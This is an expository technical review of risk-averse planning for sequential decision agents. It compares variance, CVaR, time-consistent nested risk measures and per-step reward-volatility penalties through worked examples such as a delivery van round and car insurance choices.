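# Time-consistent risk-averse planning and per-step reward penalties: do they make AI agents behave more steadily?

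## The question, and the measures of risk it depends on

Risk-averse planning, a field between operations research, finance and machine learning, studies agents that act in steps under uncertainty on behalf of operators who care about more than the average result. The standard theory picks the plan with the highest expected total reward. Such a plan can still produce results that vary widely from one step to the next, or end in ruin one time in a thousand, and many operators would accept a lower average reward to avoid that.

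Two methods build this caution into planning step by step. The first evaluates uncertain future outcomes with a time-consistent dynamic risk measure, which is a set of evaluations, one for each moment, under which the plan that scores best today still scores best later. The second subtracts a penalty whenever a step's reward differs from a target. Whether either method makes an agent behave more steadily depends first on what "steadily" means.

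### What an operator could mean by "stable"

Suppose a program drives a delivery van on the same round every day. Each leg between two stops is a step. After each leg, the program receives a step reward, a number equal to the fee for the parcels minus the costs of fuel, time and any damage. The return is the sum of the step rewards over the day. The operator asks for the van to behave more steadily.

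The request could be for steady rewards, so that each step brings in about as much as planned. In finance, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* that most investors look at interim results often, so a trading agent needs a daily profit and loss that varies little, no matter how safe the year-end total is. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), all at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, add in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* that financing and budgeting depend on when profits and losses arrive.

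Or the operator may want a return with no bad tail, meaning that even the worst days are not ruinous, regardless of how the money comes in from leg to leg. A third operator may want the van to act the same way from run to run, taking the same roads in the same conditions, so that the people around it know what to expect.

An agent can have one of these without the others. Suppose the round has two legs, and a coin toss each morning decides which has a reward of 30 and which has a reward of −10. The return is 20 every day, but nobody can predict either leg's reward before the toss. A van that loses 50 on every leg has perfectly steady step rewards but a very low return. If the program picks at random between two roads that always have the same reward, its actions vary but its rewards don't. A program that takes the same road every day will still earn less when there is a traffic jam.

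Definitions of steadiness also differ on whether predictable changes in reward count as unsteady. Suppose the first leg always gives a reward of 30 and the second always gives −10. Bisi and colleagues would penalise this pattern because their measure, reward volatility, tracks how far each step's reward is from one common average. Cacciamani and colleagues would not penalise it, since they consider a reward path known in advance to carry no risk, however much it varies over time.

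### The decision model

The usual model for such an agent is the Markov decision process, which dates from Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. It has a set of states (where the van is, its load, the traffic) and a set of actions (which road to take next). It also has a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a rule for the reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If earlier driving matters, for instance because it used up fuel, the state has to include the fuel level.

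A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each state. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, sort policies in two ways. A deterministic policy gives one action, while a randomised policy gives probabilities over several. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may use everything since the start. The type of policy is the first thing to check for an operator who wants the same actions from run to run, because a deterministic Markov policy gives the same action whenever the van is in the same state at the same step. The van's actions can still differ between two days, because traffic may put it into different states.

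The return usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With step rewards of −2, −2 and 10, the sum is 6. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $-2 - 1.8 + 8.1 = 4.3$. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the return finite when the task never ends, as long as the step rewards are bounded.

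A risk-neutral planner maximises the expected return. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards, with an equation for the value $V(s)$ of being in state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The equation works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the planner can handle the next reward separately from the rest. Variance does not split this way, which causes much of the difficulty in risk-averse planning. When the agent does not know the probabilities and has to improve its policy by trial and error, the same problem is called reinforcement learning.

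### Variance and CVaR on one small example

The variance of an uncertain amount $X$ is its average squared distance from its mean, $\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[(X - E[X])^2]$. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level $\alpha$ is the average outcome over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. When $X$ is a reward, a higher CVaR is better. Much of the finance literature reverses the sign and reports CVaR as a loss, often under the name expected shortfall.

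The tutorial *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) uses the example of a car worth 10,000 dollars, which can stand in for the van. There is a 92% chance of no accident and no loss, a 7.5% chance of a minor accident that costs 2,500 dollars, and a 0.5% chance of a major accident that costs 10,000 dollars. We treat this loss as the whole return of one episode.

The mean is $0.075 \times (-2{,}500) + 0.005 \times (-10{,}000) = -237.5$. The three outcomes lie 237.5, 2,262.5 and 9,762.5 away from it. The variance is the probability-weighted average of the squares of these distances, about 912,344. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 955 dollars. Slightly more than half of the variance comes from the major accident, which has a probability of 1 in 200.

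For CVaR at 5%, fill up the worst twentieth of cases from the bottom. The major accident takes up 0.5 percentage points, and minor accidents fill the other 4.5:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{0.5 \times (-10{,}000) + 4.5 \times (-2{,}500)}{5} = -3{,}250$$

Only part of the minor-accident probability enters the sum. Averaging over every outcome of −2,500 or worse would instead cover 8% of cases and give −2,969. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that this simpler average can lose the mathematical properties that make CVaR attractive, and that splitting the probability at the boundary keeps them. The difference matters in practice for problems with only a few outcomes.

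CVaR also differs from the older value-at-risk, which is only the cut-off point, here −2,500. When Petrik and Ghavamzadeh raise the cost of the major accident to a million dollars, value-at-risk stays at −2,500, while CVaR drops to −102,250.

In their tutorial, the owner can then choose between two insurance policies, one with a deductible of 2,000 (the part of a loss that the owner still pays) and one with a deductible of 100. The variances below follow from the same figures.

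| Choice | No accident | Minor | Major | Mean | Variance | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | −2,500 | −10,000 | −237.5 | 912,344 | −3,250 |
| High deductible | −112 | −2,112 | −2,112 | −272 | 294,400 | −2,112 |
| Low deductible | −322 | −422 | −422 | −330 | 736 | −422 |

An owner who looks only at the mean buys no insurance, while one who looks only at variance, or only at CVaR, chooses the low deductible. Variance and CVaR agree here because the only surprises are losses. If the uninsured owner also had a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning 10,000 dollars in a year without accidents, the variance would roughly double, but CVaR at 5% would not change.

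### Coherence, and why variance lacks it

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. Monotonicity means that a prospect that turns out at least as well as another in every case has no greater risk. Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed 100 dollars lowers the risk by exactly 100. Positive homogeneity means that doubling all the stakes doubles the risk. Subadditivity means that the risk of two prospects held together is at most the sum of their separate risks, which is the argument for diversifying. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR has all four properties when the boundary is split correctly.

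Positive homogeneity is the contested axiom. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, notes that several critics have questioned it, and also works with a wider class of risk measures that don't require it.

Variance fails all of these tests. Adding a sure 100 dollars leaves it unchanged. Doubling the stakes of a bet quadruples its variance. Holding two copies of the same bet also quadruples it, although subadditivity allows the risk to double at most. Variance also violates monotonicity, because a free lottery ticket has a higher variance than a certain loss of 1,000 dollars, which has zero variance.

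Switching to the standard deviation and combining it with the mean fixes most of this, but Rockafellar points out that monotonicity still fails. For example, if the score is the mean minus twice the standard deviation, a free ticket that pays 0 or 100 with equal odds scores −50, because its mean and standard deviation are both 50. Having no ticket scores 0, so a planner using this score would refuse the ticket even though taking it could not lead to a loss.

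How much this counts against variance depends on the operator's purpose. Rockafellar separates measures of deviation, which quantify how far an outcome is from being constant, from measures of the risk of loss, which replace an uncertain cost with a single number. Variance is a reasonable measure of deviation, while coherence is a standard for measures of the risk of loss. Variance is therefore a natural choice for an operator who wants steady step rewards and can accept that it treats good and bad deviations alike. It is a poor substitute for CVaR if the aim is a return with no bad tail. Neither measure includes the agent's actions, so any gain in repeatability would be a side effect.

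Petrik and Ghavamzadeh also explain that every coherent measure equals the lowest average outcome across some fixed set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 5%, the set includes every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it originally was. In the car example, the worst of these raises the probability of a major accident from 0.5% to 10% and assigns the other 90% to minor accidents, which again yields −3,250. So an agent that maximises CVaR behaves like a risk-neutral agent that assumes worse odds.

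### Two lines of work

The use of variance as a measure of risk goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory, in which an investor makes a single choice that trades mean against variance. Xia and Yu name Sobel (1982) as a pioneer in using variance in Markov decision processes. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, credit Sobel with formulas for the variance of the discounted return, but according to *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017), Sobel's paper had no algorithm for finding the best policy. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, penalised variability in the stream of rewards. In tasks that run forever, their penalty is the variance of single-step rewards around the long-run average, as Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) explain in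 *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Bisi and colleagues present their own study of step-reward variance as the first, but Filar, Kallenberg and Lee had studied it thirty years earlier. Most researchers in between studied the variance of the whole return. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that maximising the mean return under a limit on its variance is NP-hard in some cases, so computer scientists expect no fast general method for it. Penalising single steps avoids part of this difficulty, and Cacciamani and colleagues have since given each step its own target.

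Dynamic risk measures came out of finance. Artzner and colleagues had dealt with a position evaluated once. Riedel's *Dynamic coherent risk measures* (2004) extended the four properties to many periods and added a fifth, dynamic consistency, which requires that judgements made at different times not contradict each other. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh trace the version for Markov decision processes to Ruszczyński (2010), who nested one-step risk measures from the last step back to the first and so recovered a form of Bellman's backward equation. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, survey this recursive approach and the static one, which applies a risk measure once to the whole discounted return and does not guarantee that a plan stays consistent over time.

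The two lines of research have had little to do with each other, partly because the researchers have different goals. Cacciamani and colleagues say they are not particularly interested in consistency. They treat the start of the task as special, because that is when people draw up plans and budgets.

### What kinds of evidence there are

A proof covers every problem that meets its assumptions, so applying it to a real agent requires checking that the agent meets them. Small planning problems that can be solved exactly show which plan is best under each criterion, without any training error. One such problem can refute a general claim, but it can't show how often the same result occurs in other problems.

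When an agent trained in a simulator behaves more steadily, the cause may be the training algorithm, the random seed or a lucky choice of penalty weight. Only comparisons that vary these separately can identify the cause. Planners in daily use face real consequences, unlike those in simulators, but nobody can rerun the same year with a different planner. Records from daily use are therefore better evidence that a method is workable than that it caused a good result.

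Language models raise a further problem. Developers often train them on a learned reward, a function fitted to human comparisons, ratings or demonstrations, and this function may be wrong. The learned reward can stay steady while the quality people wanted varies. An experiment that reports only the learned reward therefore cannot show whether users would find the model's behaviour steadier.

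## Theory: risk measures that keep a plan consistent over time

A planner that applies CVaR to the whole return may abandon its plan partway through an episode, even when the plan accounted for everything that has happened so far. Time-consistent risk measures prevent this, but they can make the planner much more cautious.

### A plan that does not last

Suppose a fair coin decides the first step of an episode. Heads gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Tails leads to a choice between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 or 6 with equal probability. The planner scores plans by static CVaR at α = 1/2, which is the average return over the worst half of cases.

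Before the toss, the plan to gamble after tails has a return of 10 with probability 1/2, and of 0 or 6 with probability 1/4 each. The worst half of cases are those that follow tails, and their average return is 3. The plan to take the sure reward after tails scores only 2, so the planner intends to gamble. Then the coin lands tails, and the planner applies the same measure to the remaining outcomes. The worst half of the gamble is now a return of 0, which is less than the sure reward of 2, so the planner takes the sure reward instead.

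The CVaR level stayed at 1/2, but the cases it covered changed. Before the toss, the worst half was all of tails, so both results of the gamble counted. After tails, only the bad result counted. The planner's initial estimate of 3 was also wrong, because an agent that replans like this ends up with 2.

### Time consistency and the nested form

Most of this literature counts costs. With the signs reversed to count rewards, let $R_t(r_t, \dots, r_T)$ be the value, given what the agent knows at time $t$, of the reward it has just received and all later ones. Fan and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems*, call such a family of evaluations time-consistent if, for any two reward streams $r$ and $r'$ and any time $t$ before the last,

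$$r_t = r'_t \ \text{ and } \ R_{t+1}(r_{t+1},\dots,r_T) \ge R_{t+1}(r'_{t+1},\dots,r'_T) \text{ in every case}$$

together imply $R_t(r_t,\dots,r_T) \ge R_t(r'_t,\dots,r'_T)$. The coin example violates this. The sure reward is as good as the gamble after heads and better after tails, yet it scores worse before the toss.

CVaR fails an even weaker test, which requires that two projects certain to have the same risk tomorrow also have the same risk today. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2019) gives an example with four equally likely cases, where the first step reveals whether the true case is among the first two or the last two. One project costs 3, 3, 2 and 1 in the four cases, and another costs 1, 3, 2 and 2. After the first step, both projects have the same CVaR at level 1/2, which is 3 in the first pair of cases and 2 in the second.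 Before that step, the first project's CVaR is 3 and the second's is 2.5.

The central theorem describes every measure that avoids this. It assumes that a stream of zeros has value 0, that higher rewards never lower the value, and that a reward the agent already has adds exactly its own amount. Under these assumptions, a dynamic risk measure is time-consistent if and only if it has the nested form

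$$R_0 = \rho_0\big(r_1 + \rho_1(r_2 + \rho_2(r_3 + \dots))\big),$$

where each $\rho_t$ is a one-step risk measure that turns uncertainty about the next moment into a single number. Cheridito and Kupper (2010), in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*, state the same result for financial positions.

The proof compares two reward streams. The first is arbitrary, and $v$ is the value at time $t+1$ of everything it gives from then on. The second has the same reward $r_t$ at time $t$, a reward of $v$ at time $t+1$, and nothing afterwards. By the assumptions, the second stream is also worth $v$ at time $t+1$, so each stream is at least as good as the other at that time. Time consistency then makes their values equal at time $t$ as well, so the future affects the value at time $t$ only through $v$. If $\rho_t(v)$ is the value at time $t$ of receiving $v$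 one step later and nothing else, then the stream's value at time $t$ is $r_t + \rho_t(v)$. Repeating the argument at each step produces the nested formula. Conversely, any nested formula is time-consistent, because raising its inner value can never lower the outer one.

Gérard and colleagues show that the core of this argument needs almost no assumptions. Suppose that whenever two plans give the same reward today and have the same value tomorrow, they also have the same value today. Then today's value must be some function of today's reward and tomorrow's value.

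We can redo the coin example by applying CVaR at 1/2 to each step, starting with the last. After tails, the gamble is worth 0 and the sure reward is worth 2. Before the toss, each plan leads either to 10 or to the value of its option after tails. CVaR at 1/2 is the lower of the two, so the plan to gamble is worth 0 and the plan to take the sure reward is worth 2.

| Plan after tails | Mean return | Static CVaR before the toss | CVaR after tails | Nested CVaR before the toss |
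|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamble on 0 or 6 | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The nested planner chooses the sure reward from the start and has no reason to change its plan later. Its mean return is half a unit lower than it would be with the gamble.

### Markov risk measures and the planning equation

The one-step measures in the theorem may depend on the entire history, which is too much for a computer to track. Fan and Ruszczyński call a family of risk measures Markov if, under any policy that uses only the current state, two histories that end in the same state at the same time get the same value.

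A stronger definition of time consistency compares the probability distributions of future values instead of comparing the values case by case. The ordinary definition allows a one-step measure that depends only on the value of one chosen next state, however unlikely that state is. Such a measure can even be coherent. But the agent's action affects the future by changing the probabilities of the next states, so a measure that doesn't depend on those probabilities is no use for choosing actions.

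With both conditions in place, the planning equation is

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \ \rho_{s,a}\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V_{t+1}(s')\,\big],$$

where $\rho_{s,a}$ applies the one-step measure to the uncertain next state $s'$. If $\rho_{s,a}$ is the ordinary mean, this is Bellman's equation again. It could also be CVaR, or the mean minus a multiple of the average shortfall below the mean. The mean minus a variance penalty does not qualify in general, because it isn't monotone.

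For episodes of fixed length without discounting, Fan and Ruszczyński proved that solving this equation backwards yields a deterministic Markov policy that is optimal among all deterministic policies, including those that depend on the past. The theorem requires some continuity conditions, which always hold when there are finitely many states and actions. The ordinary risk-neutral equation also yields a deterministic Markov policy, so repeatable actions are not a benefit of risk aversion.

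For tasks that never end, value iteration starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. A one-step risk measure cannot widen this gap if it is monotone and if adding a sure amount to the outcome changes the measure by exactly that amount. The discount factor then shrinks the gap to at most $\gamma d$, so repeated sweeps converge to the same answer from any starting guess. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps remove more than 99% of the initial error.

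Suppose a van earns 10 per step while it runs. Without servicing, it has a 10% chance of breaking down before the next step. If it breaks down, it earns nothing for one step and then runs again. Servicing costs 1.2 per step and prevents breakdowns. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, with CVaR at 1/2 for each step and initial values of zero everywhere.

The first sweep gives 10 for a running van and 0 for a broken one. Servicing isn't worthwhile yet because later steps don't count. In the second sweep, the worst half of next states without servicing combines the 10% chance of a breakdown with 40 percentage points of the 90% chance that the van keeps running. Dividing by one half gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so skipping the service is worth $10 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0) = 17.2$. Servicing is worth $8.8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 17.8$, so it is now the better choice. The sweeps converge to 88 for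 a running van and 79.2 for a broken one, with servicing at every step. A risk-neutral planner would skip servicing, for an expected discounted return of about 91.7.

### An adversary at every step

The cautious van planner acts as if the chance of a breakdown were 20% instead of 10%. This is the one-step version of the fact that a coherent measure equals the lowest average over a set of probability distributions. For nested CVaR, the planning equation becomes

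$$V(s) = \max_a \ \min_{q}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad 0 \le q(s') \le \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\alpha},$$

where the numbers $q(s')$ must add up to 1. It is as if an adversary saw each action and then changed the odds of the next state to hurt the agent as much as possible, without multiplying any probability by more than $1/\alpha$.

Under static CVaR, the adversary has one such allowance for the whole episode, while under nested CVaR it gets a new one at every step. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) shows why this matters with an example adapted from earlier work. Each of two rounds goes up or down, and the planner incurs a cost of 100 if the rounds differ. The chance of "up" is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same in both rounds, and the planner assumes whichever is worse.

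Before the first round, the chance that the two results differ is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ under either assumption, so the expected cost is 48. After the first round, whatever its result, the second has a 60% chance of differing from it under the worse assumption, so the expected cost is 60. The game is therefore preferable to a sure cost of 50 before the first round, but not after it. If the adversary can choose the odds separately for each round, the game's expected cost is 60 at both times and the preference no longer reverses. Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera (2016) explain in *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* that economists call a set of distributions "rectangular" if it allows these separate choices.

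The source of the danger determines how reasonable that freedom is. If road conditions can turn bad on any leg regardless of the others, being pessimistic anew at each step is reasonable. If the uncertainty is about one fixed fact, such as whether the van has a weak engine, allowing a new choice at each step includes combinations that cannot occur.

### The entropic exception

The mean is time-consistent when a planner applies it to the whole return at each moment, and so is the worst case. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, worked out what else is. In terms of rewards, the only measures that meet their conditions are

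$$U_\theta(G) = -\frac{1}{\theta} \ln E\big[e^{-\theta G}\big],$$

known as the entropic family. The parameter $\theta$ sets the risk aversion. As it approaches 0 the formula becomes the mean, and as it goes to infinity it becomes the worst case.

This result assumes that the value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the return, a property called law invariance. Adding a certain amount to the return must change its value by exactly that amount, and a higher return must never get a lower value. The measure must also be relevant, meaning that any possible loss with no offsetting gain gets a negative value. New continuous randomness must arrive at every step. Negative values of $\theta$ also meet these conditions and describe a risk-seeking planner. Among coherent measures, only the mean and the worst case remain, which excludes static CVaR at every level in between.

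Many more measures qualify without the condition on sure amounts. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under some continuity conditions, each of these measures is the certainty equivalent of expected utility for some increasing utility function. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent with that utility function finds as good as the uncertain return. The entropic family is the case of exponential utility.

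The coin example shows why exponentials keep a plan consistent. Before the toss, the outcome of heads adds the same term, $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-10\theta}$, to the average for both plans. That term cancels when the plans are compared, so the planner ranks them the same way before the toss as after tails. It gambles at both times if $\theta$ is below about 0.24 and takes the sure reward at both times if $\theta$ is higher.

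An entropic risk measure is time-consistent only if its risk aversion stays constant. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that if risk aversion changes over time, the measure may keep only half of this property. If risk aversion never falls, whatever will certainly be acceptable tomorrow is acceptable today. If it never rises, the same holds for whatever will certainly be unacceptable. Discounting causes a related problem, because a planner that values the whole discounted return with parameter $\theta$ has to value the return from the next step onwards with $\gamma\theta$. An agent that restarts its calculation with the original $\theta$ can therefore still reverse its plans.

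The theorem doesn't rule out nested CVaR, because nested CVaR isn't law-invariant in this sense. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) first show that the entropic result holds even with two periods. They then argue that ordinary law invariance is too strict because it ignores when uncertainty is resolved. If the value may depend on both the distribution and the timing of the information, the time-consistent measures are exactly the nested ones built from law-invariant one-step measures, given relevance and a mild continuity condition. At each step, the coherent ones take the most pessimistic of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, and nested CVaR is the simplest case.

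### How caution compounds

Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a reward of +1 or −1 with equal odds, and α = 1/2. Nested CVaR is computed backward from the last step, where the worst half of cases is a reward of −1. Each earlier step adds another −1, so the nested CVaR is −10, which is the total reward after ten losses in a row, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Static CVaR averages the worst half of the distribution of total reward, which gives $-10 \times \binom{10}{5} / 2^{10}$, or about −2.46.

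| Number of steps | Static CVaR at 1/2 | Nested CVaR at 1/2 | Probability of a total as low as the nested value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | −2.46 | −10 | 1/1,024 |
| 100 | −7.96 | −100 | about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |

If the agent learned the total all at once instead of step by step, the nested value for ten steps would also be −2.46, so the extra caution comes from information arriving gradually. An adversary who can double a probability at each of ten steps can make the worst path 1,024 times as likely.

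The difference also affects behaviour. Suppose each of the ten steps offers an even gamble on +3 or −1, which the agent can decline for a reward of 0. Accepting all ten gives a mean return of 10, and the worst half of cases averages about +5.1. The nested planner declines every gamble because the worst half of each one's outcomes is −1. A static planner would rather take all ten than none, but if it recalculates before the last gamble, it refuses that one because it now evaluates the gamble alone instead of pooling it with the others.

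Every nested measure that uses the same one-step measure throughout loses this benefit of pooling. For independent steps, its total is the sum of the one-step values, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while static CVaR here grows roughly with the square root. The entropic measure adds up in the same way, and with $\theta = 1$ its value for the ten steps of ±1 is about −4.3.

### How closely nested and static measures can agree

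Managers told Iancu and colleagues that nested measures could seem "overly conservative", since they take extremes of extremes. The researchers first reply that nesting does not always add caution. In a small example, a fair coin leads either to a sure reward of 6 or to a branch that pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. At α = 1/2, the CVaR of the second branch is $(0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = 6$. Both branches are worth 6, so the nested value is also 6. The static measure averages the worst half of all cases from the start, which consists of the 10% chance of 0 and 40 percentage points of the sure 6. That average is 4.8, so the static measure is more cautious here.

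Iancu and colleagues then ask which nested measures are never more cautious than a given static measure, and which are never less cautious. Applying the static measure at one step and the mean at all the others never gives a more cautious result than the static measure. For example, for the ten steps of ±1, using CVaR at the first step and the mean at the rest gives −1, compared with −2.46 for static CVaR. It is harder to find a nested measure that is never less cautious. Using CVaR first and the worst case afterwards works, but the opposite order does not.

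They also identify the closest coherent, time-consistent measure that never gives a lower risk than a given coherent static one. It is built from the one-step odds that the adversary's allowed distributions for the whole episode permit at each point, and the adversary can combine these odds freely. For static CVaR at 1/2 and the ten steps of ±1, this measure again gives −10, because at every point some allowed distribution makes the next step a certain loss. An operator who requires a coherent, time-consistent measure that is never less cautious than static CVaR at 1/2 therefore has to accept −10.

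It is NP-hard in general to compute how large the gap can get over all non-negative costs. The problem is easier for CVaR, and in a companion paper with Huang, the same researchers found formulas for problems with two periods. In those problems, the best approximation from the less cautious side is always closer than the best one from the more cautious side.

Operators who don't need that one-sided guarantee can choose a milder one-step level. Applying CVaR at about 0.80 to each step gives −2.46 over the ten steps, the same as static CVaR at 0.5. This is equivalent to letting an adversary raise the chance of a loss at each step from 50% to about 62%. The match holds only for ten steps, and 100 steps would need a level of about 0.93. An operator who tunes the level on short episodes and then runs long ones will get a more cautious agent than intended.

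In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, Shapiro and Pichler (2016) interpret a nested value as the total cost of buying insurance separately for each period, which would explain the large numbers. Paying ten premiums is the right comparison if the operator has to survive each period on its own, for instance because it cannot borrow against later gains, but the nested value overstates the risk if only the total matters.

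A planner can also keep static CVaR and avoid reversals by committing to its opening plan. Shapiro and Pichler show how to adjust the level of CVaR as information arrives so that the later problems agree with the first. In the coin example, the planner would switch to the plain mean after tails and take the gamble. In another version, the planner fixes a threshold for the return at the start and then minimises the expected shortfall below it. Shapiro and Pichler object that this threshold still reflects outcomes that can no longer happen. They add that enough adjustment of this kind can make any problem look time-consistent.

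### What consistency guarantees, and what it leaves open

Even with a nested measure, an agent can later abandon an optimal plan if that plan was tied with another. Suppose heads in the coin example offers a choice between 10 and 8. Nested CVaR at 1/2 before the toss is 2 either way, because heads lies entirely in the better half. A plan to take 8 is therefore optimal at the start, but the agent would drop it once the coin landed heads. Shapiro and Pichler attribute such cases to CVaR's ability to stay the same when some outcomes improve. They prove that solving the planning equation backwards avoids the problem, since the resulting plan makes the best choice in every branch. Giving the mean some positive weight alongside CVaR at each step removes the problem for every optimal plan and also reduces the compounding of caution.

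The guarantee holds only while the model and the one-step risk measures stay fixed. If an agent revises its estimate of the breakdown rate, its plan may change too, as it should. The theorem also assumes that the rewards are correct.

Time consistency also doesn't keep step rewards steady. Recall the round with two legs, where a morning coin toss decides which leg has a reward of 30 and which has −10. The first reward reveals the second, so after the first leg the planner knows that the undiscounted total is 20. Every nested measure therefore values the round at 20, the same as a round that pays 10 on each leg. If the uneven round paid one cent more, a planner with any nested risk measure would choose it, even though the reward of each leg has a standard deviation of 20.

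## Theory: penalising the variance of each step's reward around a target

A planner can prefer a round with even rewards to an uneven one with the same total only if it evaluates each step's reward separately, as a per-step penalty does. What counts as unsteady depends on the target, and that target depends on the agent's own policy. This dependence makes the best plan harder to find and harder to stick to.

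### One target or many

Bisi and colleagues use a single target for all steps. Let $\Gamma = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ be the sum of the discount weights over an episode. Without discounting, $\Gamma$ is the number of steps, and in a discounted task that never ends it is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The target is the average step reward under the policy, $J = E[G]/\Gamma$. Reward volatility is the average squared distance from it:

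$$\nu^2 = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,E\Big[\sum_i \gamma^{i-1}(r_i - J)^2\Big]$$

The agent maximises $J - \lambda\nu^2$, where the penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how much average reward it gives up for steadiness.

Cacciamani and colleagues give each step its own target $\bar r_i$, the expected reward of step $i$ under the policy. Their inhomogeneous reward volatility adds up the discounted variances of the steps:

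$$\varsigma^2 = E\Big[\sum_i \gamma^{i-1}(r_i - \bar r_i)^2\Big]$$

The agent maximises $E[G] - \beta\varsigma^2$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. If episodes can end early, $\bar r_i$ averages only over those still running at step $i$. Since $\varsigma^2$ is a sum rather than an average, it should be compared with the unnormalised reward volatility, $\hat\nu^2 = \Gamma\nu^2$.

The van's two-leg rounds put numbers on the difference. All three have a return of 20.

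| Round | Common target, $\hat\nu^2$ | Separate targets, $\varsigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, then −10, every day | 800 | 0 |
| 30 and −10, in an order set by a morning coin toss | 800 | 800 |

Every leg of the two uneven rounds is 20 away from the common target of 10. The separate targets are also 10 in the coin-toss round, but in the fixed-order round they are 30 and −10.

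A common target suits tasks in which a good policy has similar rewards at every step. Cacciamani and colleagues found it satisfactory for hedging, where a trader offsets the risk of existing positions. It suits other tasks badly, such as selling a large block of shares within a week. The trader can expect the largest losses early, because each sale then lowers the price of many unsold shares. A common target would push the trader to change the timing of the sales just to even out these losses.

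Separate targets permit swings that some operators would want to avoid. Bisi and colleagues describe a task with two routes whose rewards are all certain. The rewards on one route swing ten times as much as those on the other, but its return is slightly higher. A planner that penalises the variance of the return always takes the rougher route, because neither return varies. A planner with a common target takes the smoother one if its penalty weight is high enough. With separate targets, it would take the rougher route, because every reward on it is known in advance.

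Each separate target depends on the step number, not on what the agent has learned since the start. In the coin-toss round, the second leg adds 400 to $\varsigma^2$ even though its reward is known after the first leg. The penalty therefore measures how far each reward is from the target set at the start, not how surprising the reward is when it arrives.

### Two inequalities

For any uncertain amount $X$ and any constant $c$,

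$$E[(X-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (E[X]-c)^2.$$

Take $X$ to be the reward of step $i$ and $c$ to be the common target $J$. Adding up the steps with their discount weights gives, for episodes of fixed length,

$$\hat\nu^2 = \varsigma^2 + \sum_i \gamma^{i-1}(\bar r_i - J)^2.$$

The last sum measures how much the separate targets differ. It cannot be negative, so $\varsigma^2 \le \hat\nu^2$, and it accounts for the whole 800 in the round that always gives rewards of 30 and then −10. If episodes can end early, the same argument works with each term multiplied by the probability that the episode is still running.

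The other inequality concerns the return and requires a fixed number of steps, which may be infinite. Let $d_i = r_i - \bar r_i$ be the deviation at step $i$. The return differs from its mean by $\sum_i \gamma^{i-1} d_i$. Dividing by $\Gamma$ turns this sum into a weighted average, because the weights $\gamma^{i-1}/\Gamma$ add up to 1. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so

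$$(G - E[G])^2 = \Gamma^2\Big(\sum_i \frac{\gamma^{i-1}}{\Gamma}\, d_i\Big)^2 \le \Gamma \sum_i \gamma^{i-1} d_i^2.$$

Taking expectations on both sides gives $\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \Gamma\varsigma^2$.

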